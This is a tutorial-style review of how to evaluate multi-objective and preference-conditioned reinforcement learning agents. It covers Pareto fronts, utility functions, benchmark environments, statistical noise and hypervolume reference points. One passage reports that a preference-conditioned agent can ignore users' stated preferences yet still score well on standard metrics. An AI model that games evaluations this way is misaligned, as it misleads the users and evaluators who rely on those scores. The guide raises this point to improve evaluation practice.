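# How to evaluate multi-objective and preference-customized agents: hypervolume, expected utility and human judgment

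## What has to be measured when an agent serves several objectives or several users

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in a real or simulated environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Over many attempts, it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Training ends with a policy, a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each situation. A policy's return is the sum of the rewards it earns. Researchers usually discount later rewards, so that a point earned now counts for more than a point earned in an hour. They also average the return over many runs, because luck affects each one. When there is only one kind of reward, the better of two policies is simply the one with the higher average return.

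Many practical tasks have several objectives. *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant, whose operators want electricity, water for irrigation and a low risk of flooding. Engineers usually combine such objectives into a single reward. An engineer sets a large penalty for floods, a bonus for power and a penalty for unmet irrigation demand, trains the agent, and adjusts the numbers until its behaviour seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that the engineer sees only the few combinations they tried, and that this process leaves them to make decisions that a government should make.

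Combining objectives into a single score also loses information. Suppose a household robot smashes a vase and its owner wants to know why. With a single score, the owner can learn only that swerving would have lowered the score by, say, 3.451 points. Separate scores could show that swerving would almost certainly have spared the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner could then judge whether the robot had the wrong odds or the wrong priorities.

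### Return vectors, dominance and the front

Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the quantities an agent is judged on separate, and each one is called an objective. The reward after each action is a vector, a list with one number per objective, and the totals that a policy earns form its return vector. For example, the owner of a delivery robot might judge it on speed and on care with the cargo, with higher numbers being better on both. A policy with the return vector (10, 1) is fast but breaks things, one with (1, 10) is slow but breaks nothing, and one with (5, 5) is a compromise.

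Ranking those three requires knowing what the owner wants, but some pairs of return vectors can be ranked without knowing this. A return vector v Pareto-dominates another, v′, if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one (vᵢ ≥ v′ᵢ for every i, and vⱼ > v′ⱼ for some j). For example, (10.5, 1) dominates (10, 1), but neither (10, 1) nor (5, 5) dominates the other. The Pareto front is the set of achievable return vectors that no other achievable vector dominates, and anyone who prefers more of each objective can ignore vectors outside it.

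Finding the whole front is usually infeasible. De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) note in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* that there are infinitely many policies once a policy can choose its actions at random. A training method therefore produces a solution set, which consists of the return vectors of the policies it offers to users. Its designers hope that this set lies close to the front.

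### Utility functions and linear users

Dominance leaves most of the interesting comparisons undecided. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) points out that return vectors have only a partial order, in which many pairs cannot be ranked, and that a utility function gives them a total order. A utility function turns a return vector into one number that measures how much a given user values it.

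The simplest kind is a weighted sum. A linear user has a weight for each objective, none of them negative and all adding up to 1, and values a return vector v at

u(v) = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ.

Some users' utility really is linear. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a mine that yields several minerals whose prices change daily. The objectives are the kilos of each mineral, the weights are the day's prices (scaled to add up to 1), and the weighted sum represents the value of the haul. Linear utility is also technically convenient. Weighting the totals gives the same result as weighting each reward and then adding them up, so an engineer who knows the weights can apply them to each reward as it arrives and then use any ordinary single-reward method. This helps explain the popularity of weighted sums, which *Robust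 Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes as by far the most popular choice in this field.

Many users have nonlinear preferences. The robot's owner might judge a delivery by whichever is worse, its speed or its care, and so value each policy at min(speed, care). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* uses the same minimum to guard against uncertainty. There, each "objective" is the return under one possible model of the world, and the planner looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return.

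No utility function can represent some preferences. Rodriguez-Soto (2026), in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, discusses a user who ranks safety strictly above performance and considers performance only when two options are equally safe. Over a continuous range of returns, no assignment of single numbers reproduces that ranking. For a short list of policies, one can number them from worst to best. Rodriguez-Soto also shows that some utility functions have no best policy, even in problems with finitely many states and actions. The assumption that every user has a utility function and can maximise it therefore does not always hold, though it is workable for the measures in common use.

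### The dent in the front

Suppose that the robot's only possible policies are the three above, with return vectors (10, 1), (5, 5) and (1, 10). None dominates another, so all three are on the front. Now let a linear user put weight w on speed and 1 − w on care. The three policies are worth

- 1 + 9w for (10, 1),
- 5 for (5, 5),
- 10 − 9w for (1, 10).

The fast policy is worth more when w is above one half, and the careful policy is worth more when w is below it. At exactly one half both are worth 5.5, which is the lowest value that the better of the two ever takes. The compromise is worth 5 whatever the weights, so no user with linear utility picks it.

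The point (5, 5) is never a linear user's best choice because it lies in a dent, or concave stretch, of the front. The straight line from (10, 1) to (1, 10) passes through (5.5, 5.5), so (5, 5) is on its inner side. All the return vectors that a linear user finds equally good also lie on a straight line. If we move that line outwards as far as the front allows, it always ends up touching a corner that sticks out, never a point inside a dent. This holds for any problem, and de las Heras Molins and colleagues list it among the known limits of linear weights.

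The user with utility min(speed, care) values each extreme policy at 1 and the compromise at 5. Similarly, the mine owner in Roijers and colleagues' example can send the equipment to a site with only one mineral, a site with only the other, or a poorer site with some of both. The owner prefers the poorer site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests. If that site lies in a dent, this choice proves that the owner's utility is non-linear.

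Choosing between policies at random can fill in a dent in the front. If the robot tosses a fair coin before each delivery and follows the fast policy on heads and the careful one on tails, its average return vector is (5.5, 5.5), which dominates (5, 5). Such mixtures can reach every point on the straight line between the returns of two policies. In *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the achievable averages form a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid without dents, and the best policy for a user with non-linear preferences may have to randomise in as many states as there are objectives. Roijers and colleagues conclude that the full Pareto front is necessary only when users may have non-linear preferences and policies may not randomise, a result they call surprising. In every other case a convex coverage set, which contains a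 best policy for every choice of linear weights, is enough because mixtures supply the rest.

That conclusion applies to users who care about averages, and many do not. On any single delivery the coin-tossing robot is either fast and careless or slow and careful, so the smaller of its two scores is always 1. A depot manager who looks at monthly averages gets min(5.5, 5.5) = 5.5. A customer who sends one parcel gets 1, and would have got 5 from the compromise policy if it performs the same way on each run. Hayes and colleagues call the manager's measure scalarised expected returns, u(E[G]), which applies the utility function u to the average of G, the return vector of one run. They call the customer's measure expected scalarised returns, E[u(G)], which applies u to each run and then averages the results. The two are always equal when u is linear. Rodriguez-Soto matches the first measure to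 a commuter who takes the same route for years, and the second to a patient who has one chance to choose a treatment.

Whether a point in a dent has any value therefore depends on the users. Leaving the outcome to chance may be unacceptable even where averages matter. Roijers and colleagues doubt that anyone should choose a patient's treatment by tossing a coin, and Hayes and colleagues rule out a reservoir policy that has some probability of emptying the lake onto the town below.

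### Three sets to compare

Imagine now that three training methods each offer the robot's owner a solution set.

| Set | Return vectors (speed, care) | What the owner can choose from |
|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 1), (5, 5), (1, 10) | a fast policy, a compromise and a careful policy |
| B | (10.5, 1), (1, 10.5) | a slightly faster policy and a slightly more careful one |
| C | (5, 5), (5.1, 4.9) | two compromises that are nearly the same |

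Dominance does little to settle which set is best. Each policy in B dominates one of the extremes in A by half a point, but nothing in B dominates A's compromise. Set C also contains that compromise, along with a near-copy that trades a tenth of a point of care for a tenth of a point of speed, but it has nothing for an owner in a hurry. Whether the extra policy in A makes up for its weaker extremes depends on who will use the robot and whether they would accept a policy chosen by coin toss.

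Two common scores differ in whether they account for users. Hypervolume is the volume of objective space that a set of policies dominates. It doesn't depend on users' preferences, so it can rise because of a policy that no actual user would choose. Expected utility is the average value that a population of users would get if each chose their favourite policy from the set.

### A menu, a dial and a pupil

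Comparing the rows of the table makes sense only if the owner can choose their preferred entry from each row, which is possible with some agents. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the field into methods that learn a set of policies and methods that learn one policy that adapts to a stated preference. A third kind of agent learns what people want from their feedback, and each of the three can fail in a different way.

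When an agent offers users a set of policies to choose from, the evaluation has to measure how good the whole set is. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, a public transport operator must weigh delays against pollution while the price of pollution credits changes every day. Replanning the network daily may be infeasible, so the operator computes a set of policies once and looks up the best one for each day's price. A set also suits a committee whose members cannot put a number on a spoilt view but can choose between concrete plans. Vamplew and colleagues consider it a main benefit that the user, rather than the engineer, makes the final decision.

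A preference-conditioned agent is a single agent that takes the user's weights as an input and should change its behaviour to suit them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Many Styles*, describe a household robot that hurries in one setting, saves energy in another and moves smoothly around people in a third, without a separate policy for each. During training, the agent typically receives new random weights for each episode and is rewarded according to them. The user sets the weights and gets whatever the agent then does, without seeing a menu of alternatives. Suppose a delivery robot's returns for speed and care are (1, 10) when owners ask for speed and (10, 1) when they ask for care. If these return vectors are listed without the requests that produced them, they look exactly like those of a robot that obeys. De las Heras Molins and colleagues warn that an agent can ignore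 the stated preference altogether and still do well on the standard scores.

Agents of the remaining kind start without a reward function. A person watches two short clips of behaviour and says which is better, and from many such answers the agent estimates the reward that the person seems to have in mind. The usual link between answers and rewards is the Bradley–Terry model. If the estimated rewards in the two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the model gives the first clip a probability of

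e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

of winning the comparison, so a lead of one point means winning about 73% of the time. The model has no room for a person who cannot decide. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, argue that this is a mistake when objectives conflict. Somebody who sees a fast, careless delivery next to a slow, careful one may reasonably call them incomparable, and that answer shows where the conflict lies, yet the common practice is to throw it away. The evaluator of such an agent has to find out whether it learned the right wishes, which is a separate matter from how well it then acts on them.

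*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines these designs. It learns a separate reward model from each of several teachers who want different things, trains a population of policies that balance the teachers' wishes differently, and lets each stakeholder choose a policy. Because the objectives are the teachers' wishes, a trade-off between objectives is also a trade-off between people. A stakeholder may end up dissatisfied because a reward model does not match what a teacher wants or because none of the policies is suitable, and a single final score would not distinguish between these causes.

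### The order of work

An evaluator first chooses test environments where the objectives conflict. If speed and care never conflict, for example, one policy does best on both and there is no trade-off to examine. The evaluator then runs the policies and scores the set of return vectors they produce. The next step is to estimate how much users would gain from that set, which requires specifying who the users are. If the agent takes a preference as an input, the evaluator must also check that its behavior matches that preference. If the agent learns from feedback, researchers commonly test it first with simulated teachers, which are programs that answer in a person's place according to exactly known preferences. People are slow and expensive to consult, so evaluators ask them last, but they may want something that none of the assumed utility functions describes.

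## Choosing test environments and collecting the returns

An evaluator can check whether a test environment's objectives conflict by running a single-reward agent in it, as Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025) did in *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. If that agent does well on every objective, the objectives are too closely correlated.

### A shared library of environments

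Evaluators who don't want to build an environment can take one from MO-Gymnasium, a free Python library that Felten, Alegre and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A Toolkit for Reliable Benchmarking and Research in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. It extends Gymnasium, the standard library of single-reward environments. In both libraries, a program sends the agent's action to the environment and gets back the next observation, the reward and a signal for whether the episode (one run from start to finish) is over. The main difference is that MO-Gymnasium gives the reward as a vector, which an optional add-on can turn into a weighted sum for single-reward methods.

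The Farama Foundation's *MO-Gymnasium Documentation* (2023) lists 25 environments in four families. Most of them appear below, with variants of the same task merged.

| Family | Environments (number of objectives) |
|---|---|
| Grid worlds | Deep Sea Treasure (2), Fishwood (2), Resource Gathering (3), Four Room (3), Breakable Bottles (3), Fruit Tree (6) |
| Classic control | Mountain Car (3, or 2 with continuous actions), Lunar Lander (4) |
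| Miscellaneous | Water Reservoir (2, optionally 4), Minecart (3), Highway (3), Super Mario (5) |
| Simulated robots | Half-Cheetah (2), Walker (2), Humanoid (2), Hopper (2 or 3), Ant (2 or 3), Reacher (4) |

Each environment has a version number, which the maintainers raise whenever a change might affect results. Evaluators should report this number and the library's version, because the software has had bugs that could affect evaluations. The Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* (2024) include a correction to the front listed as known for one Minecart environment and a fix for an off-by-one error in discounted returns. An earlier bug made an evaluation function pass an empty value in place of the user's weights.

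A companion library, MORL-Baselines, supplies more than ten training algorithms and code to run policies, remove dominated return vectors and compute the common scores. Felten and colleagues also published the results of training these algorithms on MO-Gymnasium, so others can compare new methods with them without repeating about three months of computation. Only three of the methods in their 2023 list are meant for non-linear utility, so a comparison across the library mostly covers methods for users with linear utility. Two of the three suit only deterministic environments, where the same action in the same situation always has the same result.

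### Deep Sea Treasure

In Deep Sea Treasure, a classic test in this field, a submarine starts in the top-left corner of a small grid and moves one square at a time until it reaches one of ten treasures. Each step subtracts one point from the time objective. The treasure objective is the value of the treasure it reaches, and the more valuable treasures are farther away.

Deep Sea Treasure is small enough to solve completely. Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure Problem*, count 60 squares the submarine can reach and four possible moves, so a table of values for every move from every square needs only 240 entries. They also prove that a route that bumps into a wall is dominated by the same route without the bump, and that running out of time is dominated by finding a treasure. The Pareto front therefore consists of the quickest trip to each of the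 ten treasures.

Whether linear weights can find all ten depends on what the treasures are worth. Imagine a smaller sea with three treasures, worth 1, 20 and 100, which are 1, 10 and 19 steps away. A linear user who puts weight w on treasure and 1 − w on time values the trips at

- 2w − 1 for the near treasure,
- 30w − 10 for the middle one,
- 119w − 19 for the far one.

The middle treasure beats the near one only when w is above 0.32, and it beats the far one only when w is below 0.10. No weight satisfies both conditions, so every user with linear utility chooses either the near or the far treasure. If the middle treasure were worth 70, users with w between about 0.12 and 0.23 would choose it.

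The original treasure values produce a dented front like the first small sea's, with the eight intermediate treasures inside the dent. Felten and colleagues ran several algorithms on this concave version. Those that relied on weighted sums stopped improving before finding the whole front. Pareto Q-learning, which stores sets of undominated vectors and so doesn't need weights, found all of it.

MO-Gymnasium's default map, however, is a convex version, and Cassimon and colleagues note that the treasure values vary between publications. A good result on "Deep Sea Treasure" is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers name the map. The Farama Foundation's *Deep-Sea-Treasure* page also describes the time penalty before the treasure, although the treasure comes first in the reward vector. An evaluator who follows the page's order will swap each user's weights for time and treasure.

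Cassimon and colleagues consider the original problem too simple and propose a harder one in which the submarine has momentum and fuel is a third objective. This raises the number of combinations of situation and action from 240 to as many as 355,740. They point out that it also creates a loophole, because the submarine can stop without using fuel by hitting a wall.

### Robots with no known front

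The simulated robots are much harder to analyse. Half-Cheetah, for example, is a running robot with six joints, and its objectives are forward speed and low effort. The agent can apply any force within a range at each joint, so nobody can list every policy, and the true front is unknown.

Researchers usually substitute a reference front, built by pooling the best return vectors from many training runs. Teoh and colleagues similarly train specialist agents separately in each environment and keep their undominated return vectors. Scores based on such a front are relative to what the participating methods found. If every method misses a fast and economical way of running, none loses points for it, but all their scores can fall when a later method finds it.

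### Where the objectives came from

Most of the robot objectives are components of older single rewards. According to the Farama Foundation's *MO-Walker2D* page, weighting the environment's two objectives, speed and control cost, by 1 and 0.001 recovers the original reward. For the humanoid, the weights are 1.25 and 0.1, according to the foundation's *MO-Humanoid* page. The engineers who wrote those rewards had already chosen which components to include, so the multi-objective versions reopen only the question of how to weight them.

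Felten and colleagues trace the other environments to earlier research papers and existing games and simulators, and do not describe consulting users. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that a meaningful utility function often can't feasibly be specified in advance for benchmark tasks, including their own, so they base their main score on hypervolume.

Even the number of objectives can be a software setting. MO-Gymnasium's reservoir environment can score everything the operators in Hayes and colleagues' example wanted, but by default it scores only upstream flooding and unmet water demand. An agent could do very well on this default test while generating hardly any electricity.

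The units of the objectives also affect which users a test represents. MORL-Baselines' *Performance assessments* evaluates a solution set at 50 equally spaced weight vectors, which with two objectives puts neighbouring weights about 0.02 apart. The original walker's designers gave control cost a weight of about 0.001, so one of the 50 imaginary users ignores control cost and the other 49 care about it at least 20 times as much as the designers did. The designers may have chosen their weight just to get the robot walking, so it is weak evidence of what an owner would want. Equal spacing is no better as evidence, and an evaluator who uses it should at least check what the weights mean in physical units.

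### Newer test beds

An agent trained and tested in the same environment can succeed by memorising it. The benchmark that Teoh and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2025 therefore has six domains in which the evaluator can change features such as gravity, friction or the masses of a robot's body parts. The agent trains on randomly chosen settings and then faces a fixed set of test settings. Its score in each test setting is the hypervolume of its solution set divided by that of the reference front, using rescaled objectives. A score of 1 means that its solution set has the same hypervolume as the specialists' pooled results.

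None of the eight multi-objective algorithms they tested came close to 1. These are the best scores in each domain, averaged over the middle half of the results:

| Domain | Best score |
|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 0.66 |
| Hopper | 0.56 |
| Humanoid | 0.41 |
| Lava Grid | 0.37 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.28 |
| Super Mario | 0.07 |

The agents' behaviour helped to explain some of these numbers. In one room of Lava Grid, a maze with dangerous tiles, a specialist followed the best routes to its goals, while an agent trained across many mazes wandered at random and happened to cross the goals. This probably accounts for its partial score. Without watching the agent, a reader could mistake a hypervolume of 0.37 for a set of mediocre but sensible trade-offs.

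MO-Playground (2026) shortens testing by simulating many copies of a robot at once on graphics processors. Its algorithm can approximate a Pareto front within minutes, 21 to 270 times faster than older methods on ordinary processors. The tasks include the familiar cheetah, hopper, walker, ant and humanoid, along with a model of a humanoid robot called BRUCE, which has six objectives, including smoothness, efficiency and arm swing. Faster training makes it practical to repeat each experiment often enough to trust the result, though it doesn't bring the objectives any closer to what users want. Computing time has been a serious constraint on such repetition, and the experiments by Teoh and colleagues took over 1,700 days of it in total.

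### Running the policies

After training, the evaluator freezes each policy and runs it in new episodes. The average of the returns from those episodes is the policy's estimated return vector.

Many agents already estimate these returns, and using their estimates would save time, but the estimates are often too high. Q-learning, for example, repeatedly picks the action with the highest estimated value and uses that value to update its other estimates. It is more likely to pick an action whose value it has overestimated by chance than one whose value it has underestimated, so the errors don't cancel out. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, identify sensitivity to such overestimation as a problem for multi-objective versions of value-based methods. Felten and colleagues suspect that overestimation held back one of the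 algorithms in their benchmark.

An accurate estimate of the returns doesn't help if the agent can't act on it. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies* (Van Moffaert and Nowé, 2014) gives an example with two decisions. The first action earns (0.2, 0), and the agent then chooses between actions that earn (0.9, 0.5), (2.0, 0.4) and (0, 0.6). None of these dominates another. To deliver a total of (2.2, 0.4), the agent must subtract what it has already earned and choose the action that earns the remaining (2.0, 0.4). If it doesn't track its target and picks any undominated action, the user may get a different trade-off. Over a longer series of decisions, the total may be dominated.

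Van Moffaert and Nowé therefore plotted two hypervolume curves, one for the returns the agent estimated and one for the returns it earned when it tried to achieve those estimates. Only the second shows what a user would have received, but the two were very similar on their test problems, including one where 5% of moves went in a random direction.

### Settings to fix before comparing methods

**Discounting.** A discount factor of 0.9 multiplies the reward on step t by 0.9 to the power t − 1. In the small sea above, the far treasure would count for 15 points instead of 100, and the time penalty for reaching it would be 8.6 instead of 19. The evaluation code described in MORL-Baselines' *Evaluations* returns both discounted and undiscounted totals, so it is easy to mistakenly compare one method's discounted returns with another's undiscounted ones. Undiscounted totals are usually easier to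 explain to users, but using the same kind of total for every method matters more.

In a deterministic environment with a fixed start, one episode is enough to measure a policy that doesn't randomise. Otherwise, the standard error of the average return shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes. If the return has a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is 0.89 with 5 episodes (the default in MORL-Baselines) and 0.2 with 100. More episodes take more time, and *Benchmarking MOEAs for solving continuous multi-objective RL problems* (2025), which uses these tasks to test evolutionary algorithms, identifies the time needed to evaluate policies as their main limitation.

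**Seeds.** A seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator, and training with a different seed can produce a very different policy. Running one trained agent for thousands of episodes measures that agent precisely but reveals little about the next agent trained the same way. The evaluator therefore has to repeat the whole training with several seeds and report an interval around the average score. For a standard 95% interval, the margin on each side is about 1.24 standard deviations with 5 seeds, 0.72 with 10 and 0.28 with 50. Teoh and colleagues used 5 seeds, Felten and colleagues used 10, and Van Moffaert and Nowé used 50 on their much smaller problems. Felten and colleagues warn that they have too few runs to support statistical claims about which algorithm is better.

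**Normalisation bounds.** Objectives in large units can swamp the others, so evaluators often rescale each one to run from 0 to 1:

normalised value = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum).

The minimum and maximum must be the same for every method. Set C offered the delivery robot's owner two nearly identical compromises, (5, 5) and (5.1, 4.9). If the evaluator takes the minimum and maximum from each set separately, these compromises become (0, 1) and (1, 0). Set B's very fast and very careful policies become (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the two sets look the same. Teoh and colleagues avoid this by taking the minimum and maximum from the reference front for each environment. The reference point for hypervolume must also be the same for every method.

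### The luck of the best-looking policy

Suppose a method produces ten policies for the delivery robot, each with a true return vector of (5, 5). The returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 2, and the evaluator averages 5 episodes per policy. Some policies will look better than others by luck. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of the ten speed estimates will be about 1.54 standard errors too high on average, so the set will appear to contain a policy with a speed of about 6.4.

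The usual next step, removing the dominated vectors, makes this worse because it tends to discard the unlucky estimates and keep the lucky ones. What remains looks like a front with a range of trade-offs. A user who cares only about speed seems to get 6.4, and one who weights speed and care equally seems to get about 6.0 if the errors on the two objectives are independent, but both would really get 5. Hypervolume is overestimated too. Measured from (0, 0), its true value is 25, and each policy's estimated rectangle also has an area of 25 on average, but the ten rectangles together cover more than that. A method that offers more policies has more chances of a lucky estimate, even if the extra policies are no better.

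A second batch of episodes removes most of the problem. The evaluator uses the first batch to decide which policy each user would pick, then scores that policy only on the second. In the example, this brings the average user's score back to 5. Hypervolume is still somewhat too high on fresh episodes, because any policy that happens to do well in them raises it. The evaluator can reduce this excess by using the first batch to narrow the set of policies, then running many more episodes for those that remain.

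Selection can also bias results at other stages. A reference front pooled from many noisy runs will contain the luckiest estimates, so even a perfect method may appear to fall short of it. Felten and colleagues' figure of the Half-Cheetah fronts shows each algorithm's best run, as they state in the caption. Their curves of average scores are a better guide to what a typical run would produce.

When a comparison depends on picking the best result, each side should at least get the same number of attempts. Teoh and colleagues tested whether multi-objective agents could beat a single-reward agent at maximising the original Hopper reward. They compared the best result from each multi-objective agent's solution set with the single-reward agent's best result from as many runs as there were sampled solutions. Several of the multi-objective agents still won by large margins across six test environments.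 One of them leaned forward to run faster on normal ground and stayed upright on slippery ground, while the single-reward agent had learned only one way to move.

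## Computing hypervolume and choosing its reference point

Running the policies produces a list of return vectors for each method, and hypervolume turns each list into one number. Eckart Zitzler and Lothar Thiele proposed it in 1998 for comparing evolutionary algorithms, which improve a population of candidate solutions by repeated mutation and selection. In *Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms* (1999), they called it the "size of the space covered", and other researchers have called it the S-metric.

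The calculation starts from a reference point r, a poor return vector that the evaluator chooses. Each return vector v in a solution set S forms a box with r at one corner and v at the opposite one. With two objectives the box is a rectangle. The hypervolume of the set is the volume that its boxes cover together:

H(S, r) = volume of {q : r ≤ q ≤ v for some v in S}.

Here r ≤ q means that q is at least as good as r on every objective. Volume shared by overlapping boxes counts once. A policy that doesn't beat the reference point on every objective adds nothing, because its box has no volume.

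### Three sets, strip by strip

With two objectives, an evaluator can calculate the area by hand. For example, the delivery robot's set A contains (10, 1), (5, 5) and (1, 10), and the reference point is (0, 0). The evaluator cuts the covered area into vertical strips at each policy's speed. The height of each strip is the best care score among the policies at least as fast as the speed at the strip's right edge.

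- From speed 0 to 1, the careful policy sets the height: 1 × 10 = 10.
- From 1 to 5, the compromise does: 4 × 5 = 20.
- From 5 to 10, only the fast policy is left: 5 × 1 = 5.

The total for A is 35. Set B, with (10.5, 1) and (1, 10.5), scores 1 × 10.5 + 9.5 × 1 = 20. Set C, with (5, 5) and (5.1, 4.9), scores 5 × 5 + 0.1 × 4.9 = 25.49.

A policy's contribution is the volume the set would lose without it. In A, the compromise contributes 16 and each extreme contributes 5. The faster compromise in C contributes only 0.49, because its near-copy covers almost all of the same volume.

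Adding a policy can never lower the hypervolume, so a method that offers 200 policies has an advantage over one that offers 20. An evaluator can remove this advantage by cutting every set to the same size, keeping the subset with the largest hypervolume. A's best pair, the compromise plus either extreme, scores 30 and still beats B and C. Finding the best subset is computationally hard with three or more objectives, according to the survey *The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020). A simple shortcut is to build the subset by repeatedly adding whichever policy raises the hypervolume most, which always reaches at least 63% of the highest hypervolume possible for that number of policies.

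### The dominance guarantee

Hypervolume owes much of its popularity to one property. Say that set X dominates set Y if X has, for every vector in Y, a vector at least as good on every objective, and the same is not true with X and Y swapped. Then

if X dominates Y, H(X, r) > H(Y, r).

Guerreiro and colleagues report that only hypervolume-based measures have this property, which implies that no solution set can score higher than the full Pareto front.

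The guarantee holds only if the reference point is worse than every vector in the sets on every objective. Suppose the evaluator uses (1, 1) and compares B with a set containing only (10, 1) and (1, 10). B dominates that set, but every policy in both sets scores 1 on one objective, so every box has zero area and both sets have a hypervolume of 0.

A higher score proves only that the lower-scoring set doesn't dominate the higher-scoring one. None of A, B and C dominates another, so the guarantee doesn't apply to their scores of 35, 20 and 25.49. In close comparisons, usually neither set dominates the other, because one unmatched policy in each set is enough to rule out dominance.

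Zitzler and Thiele knew that hypervolume could overrate some solutions, so they also reported coverage, the share of one set's vectors that some vector in the other set equals or dominates. B covers two thirds of A, and A covers none of B. If X covers all of Y and Y doesn't cover all of X, X is better by dominance alone. Otherwise, the hypervolume ranking depends on geometry, particularly the reference point.

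### How the reference point changes the ranking

Move the reference point from (0, 0) to (−r, −r), so that it gets worse by r on both objectives. The strips get longer and the scores become

- r² + 20r + 35 for A,
- r² + 21r + 20 for B,
- r² + 10.1r + 25.49 for C.

B overtakes C when r is just above 0.5, and it overtakes A when r passes 15. The robot's policies are the same throughout.

This happens because the coefficient of r is the set's best speed plus its best care score (10 + 10 for A, 10.5 + 10.5 for B and 5.1 + 5 for C). Moving the reference point farther away therefore rewards only the best value on each objective. A's compromise contributes 16 wherever the reference point is, while each of A's extremes contributes 5 + 5r, which is 105 when r is 20.

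Moving the reference point the other way favours C. Many researchers start from the nadir point, which consists of the worst value of each objective on the Pareto front. If the pooled vectors of A, B and C stand in for the front, the nadir is (1, 1) and each objective has a range of 9.5. Four choices of reference point then give four different rankings:

| Reference point | How far beyond the nadir | A | B | C | Ranking |
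|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | at the nadir | 16 | 0 | 16.39 | C, A, B |
| (0.05, 0.05) | 10% of the range | 34.00 | 18.95 | 24.99 | A, C, B |
| (−8.5, −8.5) | 100% of the range | 277.25 | 270.75 | 183.59 | A, B, C |
| (−20, −20) | 221% of the range | 835 | 840 | 627.49 | B, A, C |

A distant reference point also makes different sets look alike, because the r² term they share is much larger than the rest of their hypervolume. C's hypervolume is 73% of A's when measured from (0, 0) and 99% when measured from (−1000, −1000). A claim that a method reached 99% of the best known hypervolume therefore means little unless the researchers also give the reference point.

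With three or more objectives, the effect of the reference point depends on the shape of the front. In *How to Specify a Reference Point in Hypervolume Calculation*, Ishibuchi, Imada and colleagues searched for the sets of 50 solutions with the highest hypervolume on two flat, triangular fronts, one upright and one inverted. On the upright triangle, they found the same evenly spread set for every reference point from 10% beyond the nadir to nine times the range beyond it. On the inverted triangle, the best set lay entirely inside the front when the reference point was at the nadir, but all but one of the 50 solutions were on the triangle's sides when the reference point was farthest away. An evaluator who doesn't know the shape of the front therefore can't tell how much the choice of reference point will matter.

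### Rules for choosing the point

Hayes and colleagues' guide says that the reference point ["may be chosen arbitrarily"](#).

Ishibuchi and colleagues also found no agreed numerical rule. They list published studies that, for the same test problem, placed the reference point at the nadir point itself or 1%, 10%, 40% or 100% beyond it.

One option is to set the reference point at the worst possible value of each objective. Zitzler and Thiele used zero, which suited their test problem because its objectives were profits. *Efficient Pareto Manifold Learning with Low-Rank Structure* (2024) also uses zero for accuracy objectives. Such a point has a clear meaning and can't be adjusted after seeing the results. But some objectives have no worst value. For one dataset in the same paper, an objective was a prediction error with no upper limit, so the researchers chose 0.5, which was close to the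 largest error they had observed. A worst possible value can also be so far from the front that the ranking depends on the front's extreme points.

Most other rules set the reference point from the results, plus a margin. *Multi-Objective Population Based Training* (2023) takes the worst value of each objective on any of the compared fronts and places the point beyond it by 10% of the range, so that every undominated solution counts and the point stays reasonably close to the fronts. But adding another method to the comparison can move the point, which can reverse the ranking of two methods already being compared.

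A reference point computed from experimental results depends heavily on which results are included. For several benchmarks, *Multi-Objective Hierarchical Optimization with Large Language Models* (2026) used the worst point among all proposals from every method and run, plus 1%. On the test problem DTLZ3, where lower values are better, this put the reference point at about (1110, 1110). The problem's front is a quarter circle from (0, 1) to (1, 0). With the reference point so far away, a single solution in the middle of the front scores 99.9% of the entire front's hypervolume. Excluding dominated proposals would avoid much of this problem.

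A reference point near the front causes the opposite problem when some methods are much weaker than others, because all of a weak method's solutions may lie beyond the point and score zero. To avoid this, *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) samples solutions at random and places the reference point 10% of the range beyond the worst values among the sample's nondominated solutions. In reinforcement learning, an evaluator could do something similar with the returns of untrained policies. Any method that has learned something useful on every objective should then score above zero.

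Ishibuchi and colleagues choose the reference point so that an evenly spread set on a straight front scores well and its solutions make similar contributions to the hypervolume. With two objectives, this means placing the point beyond the nadir by the gap between neighbouring solutions, which is 10% of the range for 11 solutions and 50% for three. The familiar 10% margin is therefore sensible for about a dozen solutions on two objectives, but it has no special justification elsewhere. With five objectives, Ishibuchi and colleagues found it too small even on the upright triangular front.

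No rule for choosing the reference point is best for every purpose. An evaluator can at least choose the point before seeing the results, publish it, and recompute the scores with a nearer and a farther point. If the ranking changes, as it does for the robot, hypervolume alone isn't enough to decide which method is better.

### Changes of units

Rescaling an objective doesn't change how hypervolume ranks sets, which is an advantage over measures that add up distances along different objectives. Multiplying an objective by a positive constant multiplies every set's hypervolume by the same constant. Guerreiro and colleagues call this property scaling independence. It holds only if the evaluator also rescales the reference point.

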